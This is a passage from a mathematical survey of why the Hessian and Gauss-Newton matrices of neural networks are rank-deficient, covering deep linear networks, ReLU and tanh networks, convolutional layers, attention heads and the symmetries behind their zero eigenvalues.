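Some zero eigenvalues of G come from a shortage of data, since its rank is at most NK, the number of examples times the number of outputs. *Zero loss guarantees and explicit minimizers for generic overparametrized Deep Learning networks* (2025) gives conditions under which a network reaches this bound. If the N inputs are linearly independent, changing the first layer's weights can produce any small change in that layer's values on all N examples. If the later weight matrices also have linearly independent rows and the activation function's derivative is never zero, changes in one layer's values can produce any small change in the next layer's values. Changing the weights can then move all NK outputs independently, so J has rank NK.

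The bound is uninformative once NK, the number of examples times the number of outputs, exceeds the number of parameters, and large datasets go far past that point. A language model with 70 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens reaches it after 700,000 tokens of text. Singh and colleagues found that earlier bounds proportional to NK exceeded the number of parameters for the Hessian of a ReLU network with hidden layers of 30 and 20 units. They looked instead for a bound that does not grow with the dataset.

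### All weight changes pass through one small matrix

Their theory covers deep linear networks, which have no activation functions and multiply the input by h weight matrices in turn: f(x) = Wₕ⋯W₂W₁x. The layers have widths d₀, d₁, …, dₕ, where d₀ is the input dimension and dₕ = K. These networks compute only linear functions, but their loss is not convex in the weights because the matrices multiply each other. The smallest example is the network abx.

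Call the whole product P, a K × d₀ matrix. For layer l, let Aₗ be the product of all matrices after Wₗ and Bₗ the product of all matrices before it, so that P = AₗWₗBₗ. By the product rule, small changes ΔWₗ in all layers change P to first order by

ΔP = Σₗ Aₗ ΔWₗ Bₗ

The output on an input x changes by ΔP·x. If the data contain d₀ linearly independent inputs, a parameter change leaves every output unchanged exactly when ΔP = 0. Under squared loss, the rank of G is therefore the number of linearly independent matrices ΔP that parameter changes can produce.

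A linear network with widths 10, 20, 20 and 5 has 200 + 400 + 100 = 700 parameters. The change ΔP in the product P = W₃W₂W₁ is a 5 × 10 matrix, so it has 50 entries. Changing W₁ alone can produce any such matrix, because A₁ = W₃W₂ has five linearly independent rows. G therefore has rank 50 and a null space of dimension 650. With ten linearly independent examples, the counting bound is also 50. An eleventh example raises the bound to 55, but the rank stays at 50.

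A hidden layer narrower than both the input and the output lowers the rank further. If its width is q, then P = AB, where A is K × q and B is q × d₀. Changes to the layers after the bottleneck produce matrices XB, where X can be any K × q matrix, which gives Kq dimensions. Changes to the layers before it produce matrices AY, where Y can be any q × d₀ matrix, which gives qd₀ dimensions. Both families include the matrices AZB, where Z can be any q × q matrix. This overlap has q² dimensions, so the total is Kq + qd₀ − q². Narrowing the second hidden layer of the example from 20 units to 3 would reduce the rank of G from 50 to 3 × (10 + 5 − 3) = 36.

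If the data contain only r linearly independent inputs, r takes the place of d₀. With q now standing for the smallest of r, K and the hidden widths, one formula covers every case:

rank(G) = q(r + K − q)

Singh and colleagues prove the formula for the rank of G by row operations on a factorisation of G. This rank equals the dimension of the set of K × r matrices of rank q, so it is the number of independent ways the function can change. *The Thalweg and the Loss Landscape of Deep Linear Networks without Hessians* (2026) also reduces the layers to one matrix, and matches the critical points of the deep network's loss with those of a loss over single matrices of fixed rank.

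The theorem assumes that every weight matrix has the largest rank its shape allows. The proof also requires the products of these matrices to have the largest possible rank. In a network with widths 1, 3, 2, 3 and 1, W₂ can map every output of W₁ to zero, and W₄ can map every output of W₃ to zero, even though all four matrices have full rank. Small changes to any single layer then leave the network's output unchanged, so G has rank 0, whereas the formula gives 1. If the weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the products have the largest possible rank with probability one.

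### The functional Hessian, layer by layer

The gradient with respect to Wₗ is AₗᵀΩBₗᵀ, where

Ω = (1/N) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) xᵢᵀ

is a K × d₀ matrix that averages the products of errors and inputs. A weight change alters this gradient in two ways. G contains the effect through Ω, as the errors change. The functional Hessian contains the effect through Aₗ and Bₗ, with Ω held fixed.

With one hidden layer, the nonzero eigenvalues of the functional Hessian are plus and minus the nonzero singular values of Ω, each repeated once per hidden unit. For a network with 15 hidden units and three outputs, Singh and colleagues plot six plateaus of 15 equal eigenvalues each.

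For deeper networks, they bound the rank one layer at a time. The columns of the functional Hessian that belong to layer l describe how a change D in Wₗ affects the gradients of the other layers:

1. For a layer after l, the change acts through the signal that D passes forward. The gradient stays the same if DBₗΩᵀ = 0, which means that this signal is uncorrelated with the errors.
2. For a layer before l, the change acts through the errors that D passes back. The gradient stays the same if ΩᵀAₗD = 0.

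Suppose that Ω has rank s and that no layer is narrower than s. The first condition requires D to be zero on s of its dₗ₋₁ input dimensions, and the second restricts its output to dₗ − s of its dₗ output dimensions. That leaves (dₗ₋₁ − s)(dₗ − s) independent choices of D that have no effect, so the columns of a middle layer have rank s(dₗ₋₁ + dₗ) − s². Only one condition applies to the first layer, which has no layers before it, and to the last, which has none after it. Their ranks are sd₁ and sdₕ₋₁. If a hidden layer is narrower than s, its width limits the rank in a similar way.

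In the network with widths 10, 20, 20 and 5, Ω generally has rank 5, and the columns for the three layers have ranks 100, 175 and 100. The functional Hessian therefore has rank at most their sum, 375. Singh and colleagues measured a rank equal to the sum of the layer ranks in randomly initialised networks, including ReLU and tanh networks, which means that the ranges of different layers' columns do not overlap. They prove this only for networks with one hidden layer.

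### The rank of the whole Hessian

The rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks, so H has rank at most 50 + 375 = 425 in the example. This much is a theorem. In their experiments, Singh and colleagues found a slightly smaller number, which fits the formula

rank(H) = 2q(d₁ + … + dₕ₋₁) − hq² + q(r + K)

For the example this is 400 − 75 + 75 = 400, so the ranges of G and the functional Hessian share 25 dimensions. When r = d₀, the rank deficiency takes a neater form:

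p − rank(H) = (d₀ − q)(d₁ − q) + (d₁ − q)(d₂ − q) + … + (dₕ₋₁ − q)(dₕ − q)

This is the number of parameters in a network whose layers are each narrower by q. Here q is 5, so the smaller network has widths 5, 15, 15 and 0, which gives 75 + 225 + 0 = 300 parameters.

| Layer | Parameters | Rank of its columns in the functional Hessian | Null directions of H within the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | 200 | 100 | 5 × 15 = 75 |
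| 20 to 20 | 400 | 175 | 15 × 15 = 225 |
| 20 to 5 | 100 | 100 | 15 × 0 = 0 |
| Total | 700 | 375 | 300 |

A short proof shows that the rank is never above 400, which is one half of the observed equality, and also explains the smaller network. The proof changes a single layer by a matrix D for which AₗD = 0 and DBₗΩᵀ = 0. The first condition keeps P, and therefore every error, the same and leaves the gradients of the earlier layers unchanged. The second leaves the gradients of the later layers unchanged. Every gradient stays the same to first order, so D lies in the null space of H. In the middle layer, Aₗ compresses 20 dimensions to 5, so the output of D can lie in 15 dimensions that the last layer maps to zero. BₗΩᵀ has five columns, so D can act on 15 input dimensions whose signal is uncorrelated with the errors. The free part of D is a 15 × 15 matrix, which is the middle layer of the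 smaller network. Similar constructions work when the input or a hidden layer is the narrowest.

The first condition is enough to keep the loss constant, but D must also meet the second to be in the null space of H. If D added a signal related to the errors to the ignored dimensions, the loss would not change, but the gradient with respect to the next layer's weights would, because using that signal would now reduce the loss. The a-axis at the origin of the two-parameter network is likewise a flat direction outside the null space.

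The other half of the equality, that H has no further null directions, fails for some weights. In the network abx with target 1, the formula gives rank 2, but the determinant of H is (ab)² − (2ab − 1)², which is zero at ab = 1/3 as well as at the minima. At best the equality holds for almost all weights. Singh and colleagues present it as an empirical fact, and no general proof seems to have appeared since. Later theorems on deep linear networks, such as the one in *Depth, Not Data*, assume the limit of zero loss, where the functional Hessian vanishes.

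Singh and colleagues tested the formula on linear networks by computing full Hessians in 64-bit arithmetic, with images scaled down to 64 inputs or fewer, and counting the nonzero singular values. The count matched the formula exactly in every case as they varied the dataset (MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10), loss, initialisation, width, depth and number of examples. The number of examples affected the rank only through r. With cross-entropy, K − 1 replaces K, as it does in the counting bound. For one of their networks, with 64 inputs, hidden layers of 50, 20, 20 and 20 units, and ten outputs, the formula gives a rank of 2,440 for 5,200 parameters.

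A single reliable measurement of the rank of H settles the generic rank for the architecture and dataset measured. The entries of H are polynomials in the weights, so if one choice of weights gives rank 400, some 400 × 400 submatrix of H has a determinant that is not the zero polynomial. Such a polynomial vanishes only on a set of volume zero, so almost every choice of weights gives rank at least 400. The construction with D shows that the rank cannot exceed 400. There is still no proof that all architectures behave this way.

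The rank of H grows with the sum of the widths and the number of parameters with the sum of their products, so wide networks are the most deficient. Doubling each hidden layer of the example to 40 units raises the number of parameters from 700 to 2,200 and the rank of H from 400 to 800. A linear network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units and ten outputs has 1,794,000 parameters, but H has rank 47,640 and G only 7,840. Bias terms change little. In the example they add 45 parameters, and according to the corresponding formulas they add 15 to the rank of H and 5 to that of G. The rank of G rises by 5 because the network can now add a constant to each of its five outputs.

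### What training does to the rank

The formulas for generic weights describe a network at random initialisation. Training could change the rank by making the weight matrices lose rank or by shrinking Ω.

Singh and colleagues prove that the weights keep their rank under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They assume that all weight matrices are square, that the inputs of each class average to zero, and that the starting weights are balanced, meaning that Wₗ₊₁ᵀWₗ₊₁ = WₗWₗᵀ for neighbouring layers. Gradient flow preserves this balance. Under these assumptions, the determinant of each weight matrix changes at a rate proportional to its current value, so it cannot reach zero in finite time.

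The assumption about classes is very restrictive. With labels that are 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, it makes the labels uncorrelated with the inputs, so the best linear fit is P = 0 and the lemma covers only networks that have nothing to learn. Singh and colleagues report that the assumption was unnecessary in their experiments, and the proof also works without it. In a balanced network with invertible weights, Wₗ⁻¹Wₗ₊₁ᵀ is an orthogonal matrix. The label term that the assumption removes from the gradient therefore changes the logarithm of the determinant at a bounded rate, as long as the weights stay bounded. The same argument works for the last layer, using the layer before it.

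The restriction to finite time is necessary. In the two-parameter network, gradient flow from (1, −1) moves along the line b = −a towards the saddle point at the origin, where G is zero, but does not reach it in finite time. The upper bounds on the rank hold without such a lemma, because a loss of rank in the weights cannot raise the ranks of G and H.

Ω, on the other hand, does go to zero if no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output. The network can then represent the best linear fit, at which the errors are uncorrelated with the inputs, so Ω is zero even if the errors are not, as with noisy labels. H then equals G, and in the example its rank is 50, the number of entries of the 5 × 10 matrix P. Mulayoff and Michaeli (2020) proved that the rank at a global minimum of a linear network is the input dimension times the output dimension, whatever the depth. *The Expected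 Loss of Preconditioned Langevin Dynamics Reveals the Hessian Rank* (2024) uses their result to check a way of measuring rank without computing eigenvalues. The method adds noise to the weights around a minimum and calculates the rank from the average loss, which is proportional to it. One test network had 32 inputs and 5,120 parameters in square layers, so the true rank was 32 × 32 = 1,024.

The rank of H falls from 400 to 50 only in the limit of zero training error. Singh and colleagues trained a linear network with three hidden layers for 2,000 epochs on data labelled by another linear network, so that a perfect fit was possible. The rank of G stayed constant throughout. The rank of H stayed constant until the training error reached about 10⁻³⁰, when the eigenvalues of the functional Hessian began to reach numerical zero one by one, and H ended with the same rank as G. A squared error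 of 10⁻³⁰ means errors of about 10⁻¹⁵, which is close to the precision of 64-bit numbers. An ordinary run stops far earlier, so H keeps its rank of 400. The 350 eigenvalues that vanish in the limit are then small but nonzero, and they are at most proportional to the size of Ω.

Replacing H with G also depends on using squared loss, because under cross-entropy G shrinks along with the errors, as it did in Papyan's image classifier.

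### Networks with activation functions

In a linear network, every example has the same derivative of output with respect to input, namely P. With activation functions, the derivative differs from one example to the next, so weight changes no longer act through a single matrix, and the exact formulas fail. Singh and colleagues observed this in a tanh network with hidden layers of 30 and 20 units, trained on MNIST images. Where the linear formula gives zeros, its Hessian has many tiny eigenvalues, which all count towards the rank if the threshold is machine precision. They argue that the linear formula still gives the numerical rank at a more generous threshold. (They also prove a weaker bound on the exact rank for ReLU networks with one hidden layer.)

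To support this, they kept only as many of the Hessian's largest eigenvalues as the linear formula gives and measured the error of the truncated matrix. For a ReLU network with hidden layers of 30 and 20 units, the relative error was 0.002%. They found the same for other activation functions and losses, and concluded that second-order optimisers could use the linear rank as a guide when approximating the Hessian.

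The result shows that the discarded eigenvalues are small compared with the largest ones, but not that they are negligible for training. The usual measure of this error is the square root of the sum of the squared discarded eigenvalues, divided by the same quantity for the whole matrix. An error of 0.002% then allows a discarded eigenvalue as large as 2 × 10⁻⁵ times the largest one. With step size 1/λₘₐₓ, gradient descent slowly reduces the error along such a direction, to about 14% of its original size after 100,000 steps. But 1,000 discarded eigenvalues of about 6 × 10⁻⁷ times the largest one would also give an error of 0.002%, and 100,000 steps would barely reduce the error along their directions.

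The reconstruction error is nearly the same in these cases because squaring makes the largest eigenvalues dominate the sum. Training speed depends most on the size of the smallest eigenvalues. A direction with an eigenvalue of 2 × 10⁻⁵ also adds as much to a quadratic loss as the steepest direction if the weights are about 220 times as far from the minimum along the flatter direction. Replacing the discarded eigenvalues with zeros hardly changes the matrix, but it turns directions that train slowly into directions that have no effect on the quadratic loss.

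### Convolutional networks

A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position of its input. *The Hessian perspective into the Nature of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) extends the layer-by-layer bounds to linear networks of this kind. The width of a layer becomes its number of channels m times its number of positions d, so the bound for the columns of a middle layer in the functional Hessian is

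q(mₗ₋₁dₗ₋₁ + mₗdₗ) − q²

The layer's number of parameters, mₗ₋₁mₗkₗ for filters of length kₗ, also limits the rank. This limit matters much more than in a fully connected layer because a convolutional layer reuses its few weights at every position.

A layer with filters of length 3 and m input and output channels, applied to a one-dimensional signal with 32 positions, has 3m² parameters. For q = 10, the bound on the rank is 640m − 100. With 16 channels, the layer has 768 parameters and the bound is 10,140, so it does not restrict the rank. The bound falls below the number of parameters only above 213 channels. Since the bound grows in proportion to m and the number of parameters in proportion to m², the bound grows like the square root of the number of parameters, as it does in fully connected networks of fixed depth.

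### Self-attention

Transformers, the architecture of current language models, combine information from different tokens through self-attention. Ormaniec, Dangel and Singh (2024), in *What Does It Mean to Be a Transformer?*, derive the exact Hessian of one self-attention layer under squared loss. The layer stores its tokens as the rows of a matrix X and computes

F(X) = softmax(XW_QW_Kᵀ Xᵀ/√d_K) X W_V

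where the softmax acts on each row. The query weights W_Q and key weights W_K decide how much each token draws on every other token, and the value weights W_V transform what it receives.

The output is linear in the value weights W_V, so they behave like a layer of a linear network. Their diagonal block in the functional Hessian is zero, and their block in G has the same structure as in a fully connected network. For a single sequence, the rank of the block in G is the embedding size times the rank of the matrix of attention-averaged tokens that W_V multiplies. With embeddings of size 768 and a sequence of 100 tokens, this is at most 76,800 out of 589,824. If every token attends equally to all tokens, the averaged tokens are identical and the rank falls to 768.

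The query and key blocks of G depend on the data in a more complicated way than the value block. The token matrix appears six times in the query block, not counting its effect on the softmax, and twice in the value block. The query weights also have a nonzero diagonal block in the functional Hessian, unlike any layer of a linear network. Ormaniec and colleagues found that in a GPT-2 model with a single transformer block at initialisation, the entries of the query block were much smaller than those of the value block. Small eigenvalues can therefore reflect a difference in scale between groups of parameters, even when the matrix has no exact null space.

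Some eigenvalues of a transformer's Gauss-Newton matrix G are exactly zero, and the theory of linear networks gives a lower bound on their number. The output depends on an attention head's query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, only through the product W_QW_Kᵀ, which is a linear network with a hidden layer of width d_K. For embeddings of size d_V, the bottleneck formula allows at most d_K(2d_V − d_K) independent changes of this product, but the two matrices have 2d_Vd_K parameters. G therefore has at least d_K² zero eigenvalues for every attention head, whatever the data. In the smallest GPT-2 model, where d_V is 768 and d_K is 64, each head has 98,304 query and key parameters and contributes at least 4,096 zero eigenvalues.

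### Bottlenecks with activation functions

A narrow layer limits the rank even in a nonlinear network, but only for one example at a time. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh (2026), in *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures*, consider the curvature of the loss with respect to the activations of two layers v and w. Suppose that every path from either layer to the output passes through a layer u of width d_u. By the chain rule, the derivatives of the output with respect to v and w both factor through u. The Gauss-Newton block for the two layers is therefore a product with a d_u × d_u matrix in the middle, so its rank is at most d_u. The same bound holds for the corresponding block of the weights, which is this product multiplied by one more matrix on each side.

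The bound does not hold after averaging over the data, because each example has its own derivatives. The average over N examples can have rank up to Nd_u, so the limit again disappears as the dataset grows. In a linear network, the derivatives of the later layers are the same for every example, so a bottleneck limits the rank of G however much data is used. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh add that the part of the curvature that G leaves out can restore full rank, and that a skip connection around the narrow layer creates a path to which the bound does not apply.

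## Exact null directions in nonlinear networks

In a nonlinear network, some weight changes can leave the output on every input unchanged, at least to first order. Such a change lies in the null space of G for any loss and any amount of data, but it lies in the null space of H only if the gradient also stays the same.

### Rescaling a ReLU neuron

The ReLU satisfies max(αs, 0) = α max(s, 0) for every α > 0. Multiplying a neuron's input weights and bias w by α and dividing its output weights a by α therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. The equivalent weights form a curve whose tangent at α = 1 is v = (w, −a), so v is a null direction of G at every point.

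Rescaling the weights also rescales the gradient. The part for w shrinks by the factor α and the part for a grows by it. Differentiating at α = 1 gives

Hv = (−∇_w L, ∇_a L)

So v is in the null space of H exactly where the gradient for this neuron's weights is zero, which includes every critical point. Elsewhere, ‖Hv‖ equals the length of that part of the gradient. Because H is symmetric, it has an eigenvalue of magnitude at most ‖Hv‖/‖v‖. For example, if a neuron's weights have length 1 and their gradient has length 10⁻⁴, H has an eigenvalue between −10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁴. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) uses the differential form of this symmetry to prove that the Fisher matrix of a ReLU network is singular if at least one hidden neuron has a nonzero weight or bias.

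For one hidden layer, Singh and colleagues prove that the rank of G is at most M(r + K − 1), where M is the number of neurons that are active on some input, r is the number of linearly independent inputs and K is the number of outputs. A network with 64 inputs, 50 active neurons and 10 outputs has 3,700 weights, and the bound is 50 × 73 = 3,650. The remaining 50 dimensions are the rescaling directions. A neuron that is never active adds all 74 of its weights to the null space. The same bound holds for H at the minimum.

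Given enough data, the bound on the exact rank is tight for almost all weights. Singh and colleagues call the bound probably quite loose, which is true of the numerical rank, for which the linear formula gives 640. To see why the exact bound is tight, suppose that a weight change leaves every output the same. When the input crosses the boundary where one neuron switches on, that neuron's contribution to the output change jumps unless the change in its input weights is proportional to the weights themselves. No other neuron switches there to cancel the jump, so the change must be proportional. The output weights must then compensate, which makes the weight change a rescaling.

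For networks with several hidden layers, Singh and colleagues report the empirical finding that G has at least one zero eigenvalue for every hidden neuron. Each first-layer neuron contributes one more for each input direction missing from the data. The rescaling argument proves this, because the directions are linearly independent when every neuron has a nonzero output weight.

*Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) counts the independent ways in which a small weight change can alter the function. Under squared loss, this is the highest rank that G can reach at that point as data are added. The paper's example has one input, two hidden neurons and seven parameters:

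f(x) = max(max(2x − 5, 0) + max(4 − x, 0) + 1, 0)

The graph has slopes −1, 1 and 2, with kinks at x = 2.5 and x = 4. Two kink positions, three slopes and a height determine the graph, but the middle slope must equal the sum of the outer two, so only five of these six numbers are free. Five is therefore the functional dimension, and it is the maximum for this architecture. The two rescaling directions account for the other two parameters.

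### Smooth activation functions

A tanh unit has no such curve of equivalent weights. Flipping the signs of all its input and output weights preserves the function, and so does exchanging two units, but these changes are discrete and produce no null direction. Kenji Fukumizu proved in 1996 that if the input distribution covers the whole space, a one-hidden-layer tanh network has a nonsingular Fisher matrix unless one of its units is redundant. A unit is redundant if its output weights are all zero, if its input weights are all zero (so that it only adds a constant), or if another unit has the same input weights and bias up to a common sign. Without redundant units, the derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters are linearly independent functions of the input. The tiny but nonzero eigenvalues that Singh and colleagues measured in tanh networks fit this result.

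Training can lead to the exceptional points if a smaller network could fit the target equally well. *Asymptotics for regression models under loss of identifiability* (2013) gives the example of two tanh units, a₁tanh(w₁x) + a₂tanh(w₂x), fitted to a function a₀tanh(w₀x) that needs only one. Every point with w₁ = w₂ = w₀ and a₁ + a₂ = a₀ is a perfect fit. At these points, the derivatives with respect to a₁ and a₂ are equal, and those with respect to w₁ and w₂ are proportional, so G has rank 2 and two zero eigenvalues. One null direction increases a₁ and decreases a₂ by the same amount, which leaves the loss unchanged. The other moves w₁ and w₂ apart, and the loss along it rises with the fourth power of the distance if a₁ and a₂ are nonzero.

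Statisticians encountered this problem when choosing the number of hidden units. The usual justification of selection rules such as the Bayesian information criterion assumes an invertible Fisher matrix, but the matrix is singular if the network has too many units (Rynkiewicz, 2008, *Consistent estimation of the architecture of multilayer perceptrons*). Rynkiewicz proves that a suitable criterion still finds the right number.

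In *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021), all 50 networks of width 10, trained to imitate a smaller network, reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁶. The paper sorts the hidden units at such minima into copies of the same weight vector and prunable units. An exact smaller solution exists in these experiments because the target is itself a smaller network. For real images and text, such a solution need not exist, so a trained tanh network may have many nearly redundant units but no exact null directions.

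### The set of zero-loss weights

Fukumizu's theorem holds only with enough data. If the number of parameters p exceeds NK, the counting bound implies that even a tanh network's Gauss-Newton matrix has eigenvalues that are exactly zero. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) shows that, at a perfect fit under squared loss, these zero eigenvalues generically correspond to flat directions of the loss.

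Cooper treats the NK errors as a map from the p parameters to NK numbers, so the weights with zero loss are those that the map sends to zero. If J has full rank NK at all of these weights, they form a smooth surface of dimension p − NK by the implicit function theorem. By Sard's theorem, for almost every vector of NK numbers, J has full rank at all weights that the map sends to that vector. An arbitrarily small change to the targets is therefore enough to meet the full-rank condition. At each point of the surface, H has NK positive eigenvalues and p − NK zero eigenvalues, and its null space is the surface's tangent space.

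The two-parameter network abx shows why the targets may need to be changed slightly. With input 1 and target 1, the zero-loss set is the curve ab = 1. With target 0, it is the two coordinate axes, which cross at the origin, so the set is not a smooth curve there. H is the zero matrix at the origin, although the loss ½a²b² rises along (1, 1). Any nonzero target, however small, gives a smooth curve on which H has exactly one zero eigenvalue at every point.

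The theorem allows the surface to be empty. Cooper proves that it is not empty for networks whose last hidden layer has at least N units and whose activation is zero for negative inputs and increasing for positive ones. For one output and one hidden layer, Cooper projects the inputs onto a line on which they are all distinct and places the units' thresholds between neighbouring points. The first example then activates one unit, the second activates two, and so on, so the output weights can be found by solving a triangular system of equations. In *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020), Cooper expects perfect fits to exist at far smaller widths. *Approximation and interpolation of deep neural networks* (2023) proves that they exist for a class of feedforward networks.

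O'Leary-Roseberry and Ghattas (2020), in *Ill-Posedness and Optimization Geometry for Nonlinear Neural Network Training*, describe the null space at a perfect fit in terms of the activation function. For networks with one hidden layer, they find null directions that change the first layer's weights without changing any hidden unit's output to first order. A ReLU unit with 64 input weights that is active on only 40 training examples has at least 24 such directions. Their list is incomplete because their second condition uses the activation function where the chain rule gives its derivative. This error excludes changes in the first layer that the output layer compensates for, such as the rescaling of a ReLU neuron. They also conclude that any minimum with a zero Hessian eigenvalue lies on a manifold of minima, but θ⁴ is a counterexample because its second derivative is zero at its only minimum.

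Cooper's theorem applies to networks with smooth activation functions and losses that reach zero. Cross-entropy is always positive at finite weights, so it has no zero-loss surface, but it has exact null directions of another kind.

### Shifting all the logits

The softmax output does not change when the same constant is added to all its inputs, the logits. Suppose the last layer computes the logits Wz, where z is the vector of h activations in the last hidden layer. Adding the same row vector u to every row of W adds u·z to every logit. Since u·z depends on the example but not on the class, the loss stays constant.

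The shift moves the weights along a straight line and leaves the loss unchanged from every starting point. The gradient is therefore also constant along the line, so H maps the shift to zero. Since the vector u has h entries, H has at least h zero eigenvalues at every point where it exists, whether or not the gradient is zero. A bias in the last layer adds one more. Arjevani proves this for networks with two outputs and notes that it holds for any network with a fully connected final layer under cross-entropy. The result does not depend on the rest of the architecture, the activation function or the data.

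Logit shifts guarantee few zero eigenvalues. In the largest MNIST network that Sagun and colleagues studied, which has 70 hidden units, they guarantee 71 out of 55,660. The argument fails for language models that reuse the input embedding as their last layer, as GPT-2 does, because the shift then also changes the input embeddings.

### ReLU layers that stay switched on

Rescaling and logit shifts produce a number of zero eigenvalues proportional to the width, while the number of near-zero eigenvalues that Arjevani measured in three-layer ReLU networks grows with the square of the width.

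Arjevani's regression problem has d inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution and the target max(x₁, 0) + … + max(x_d, 0). The network has two hidden layers of d ReLU neurons and one output:

f(x) = W₃ReLU(W₂z + b₂) + b₃, with z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

The network has 2d² + 3d + 1 parameters, or 231 for d = 10. At the minima that Arjevani studies, the first layer computes a positive multiple of each max(xᵢ, 0), the entries of W₂ and b₂ are all positive, and the last layer recombines the results into the exact sum.

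Since z is never negative, positive W₂ and b₂ keep every second-layer neuron active for every input. The second ReLU then acts as the identity, and f = W₃W₂z + W₃b₂ + b₃. For d = 10, the 121 parameters after the first layer affect the output only through the ten entries of W₃W₂ and the number W₃b₂ + b₃, which gives G 110 null directions. Rescaling the ten first-layer neurons adds another ten, for a total of 120 = d(d + 2). Deep linear networks have the same redundancy, and it occurs in a ReLU network wherever a layer acts linearly.

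Rescaling the neurons of both layers accounts for only 20 of the 120 null directions. Arjevani calls the other 100 transverse because no symmetry of the whole network produces them. These 100 exist only near weights at which the second layer stays active.

The count does not depend on the number of examples. At the minima, the errors are zero on every input, so H equals G in the expected loss as well, and at least 120 of the 231 eigenvalues are zero. The number is exactly 120 because the remaining 111 changes of the function are linearly independent. They are the 100 products of xⱼ with the indicator of xᵢ > 0, the ten indicators and a constant. As d grows, the fraction of eigenvalues that are zero tends to one half.

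Many of the zero eigenvalues of H also exist at points that are not minima. If W₂ changes by a matrix D and b₂ by a vector c, with W₃D = 0 and W₃c = 0, the outputs stay the same. So do all the gradients except the one for W₃, which multiplies the errors by the second layer's activations. There are d² − 1 independent choices of D and c. Keeping the W₃ gradient constant imposes d − 1 further conditions, since every possible change in it is orthogonal to W₃. This leaves d(d − 1) null directions. Arjevani derives the same number from symmetries of the network's derivatives, without assumptions about the loss or the data.

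| Three-layer ReLU network, d = 10, one output | Guaranteed zeros out of 231 |
|---|---|
| G at almost every point, from rescaling alone | 20 |
| G where the second layer stays on | 120 |
| H where the second layer stays on, at almost every point | 90 |
| H at the minima Arjevani studies | 120 |

The region where every entry of W₂ and b₂ is positive is open, but a random starting point almost never lies in it. If the 110 signs were independent coin flips, the probability would be 2⁻¹¹⁰. But Arjevani does not require every neuron to stay on. The 120 zeros remain at minima where some second-layer neurons are off for every input and the others are always on, and Arjevani notes that dead neurons are common in practice.

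These zeros depend on the exact shape of the ReLU. When Arjevani replaced it with the GELU, a smooth activation function common in language models, the transverse directions were no longer in the null space of H, and under cross-entropy only the zeros from logit shifts were still guaranteed. The eigenvalues can remain small, though, because a layer with large positive inputs is still almost linear. GELU(s) differs from s by 0.004 at s = 3 and by about 6 × 10⁻⁹ at s = 6.

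### Symmetries that involve the data

Arjevani gives a classification example that combines properties of the network and the data. The inputs come from two overlapping Gaussian clusters in the plane, centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The network has two hidden layers of two ReLU neurons, two outputs, no biases and 12 weights in total. At the minima that the Adam optimiser consistently reached, one first-layer neuron computes the positive part of x₁ + x₂ and the other computes the positive part of −(x₁ + x₂), so only one is active at a time.

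Eight of the 12 eigenvalues are zero. Rescaling accounts for four and logit shifts for two. The last two come from two negative weights in W₂, one into each second-layer neuron. Whenever one of these weights carries a signal, the neuron's total input is negative and its ReLU outputs zero, so small changes to the weight don't affect any output. With biases, 12 of 18 eigenvalues are zero, and rescaling and logit shifts account for seven of them.

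The four nonzero eigenvalues of the bias-free network form two equal pairs. Exchanging x₁ and x₂ leaves the data distribution unchanged. At these weights, the first layer depends only on x₁ + x₂, so exchanging the two columns of a change in W₁ compensates for exchanging the inputs. The expected loss therefore has the same curvature for a change in W₁ and for that change with its columns exchanged. Several such invariances together force the eigenvalues into pairs. The usual exchange of the columns of W₂ and W₃ does not explain the pairs, because for most of these minima only the trivial rescaling or permutation maps the weights to themselves.

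As in a linear network fitted to noisy labels, H equals G here although the errors are large. The clusters overlap, so even the best classifier has an expected loss of about 0.193. But the network's probabilities match the true class probabilities at every x, so the errors average to zero over the labels at each input, and the functional Hessian of the expected loss is zero. On a finite sample, the errors cancel only approximately.

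In larger problems, symmetry explains small eigenvalues as well as exact zeros. For k clusters of data with random centres, Arjevani replaces the centres with the nearest set of mutually perpendicular ones. At this symmetric reference, the Hessian has exact zeros and groups of equal eigenvalues, many of them small because their directions align weakly with the data. Moving the centres back splits these groups into the observed clusters of eigenvalues. The analysis starts from explicitly constructed minima of small networks, and most of its extensions to deeper architectures are still sketches.

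One extension that has been worked out in full is to a simplified AlexNet, a convolutional image classifier, with one channel per convolutional layer and no biases. The inputs to the same regression problem are now images of n pixels, and all weights between the first filter and the last layer are positive. At the minima considered, the rank of H is n + 8, because the first filter has nine entries, n numbers describe everything after it, and rescaling removes one degree of freedom. For images of 28 × 28 pixels the rank is 792, even if the network's fully connected layers have millions of weights.

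### Gauge symmetries of attention

Rescaling has one free scale factor per neuron, but transformers have larger continuous symmetries. Physicists call these gauge symmetries because different parameter values describe the same observable behaviour. *Unification of Symmetries Inside Neural Networks* (2024) treats them as a generalisation of rescaling, and *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (van Nierop, 2024) shows that a continuous family of weights and biases gives the same transformer.

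Each attention head with queries and keys of size 64 gives G at least 4,096 zero eigenvalues. The network depends on the query and key weights only through the product W_QW_Kᵀ, which doesn't change when W_Q is replaced by W_QA and W_K by W_K(A⁻¹)ᵀ, for any invertible 64 × 64 matrix A. The value weights and the head's part of the output weights also form a product, which gives another 4,096. The smallest GPT-2 model has 144 heads of this size and about 124 million parameters, so these symmetries make at least 1.18 million eigenvalues zero, or just under 1%. The corresponding directions are null directions of H only at critical points, because moving along them also changes the gradient.

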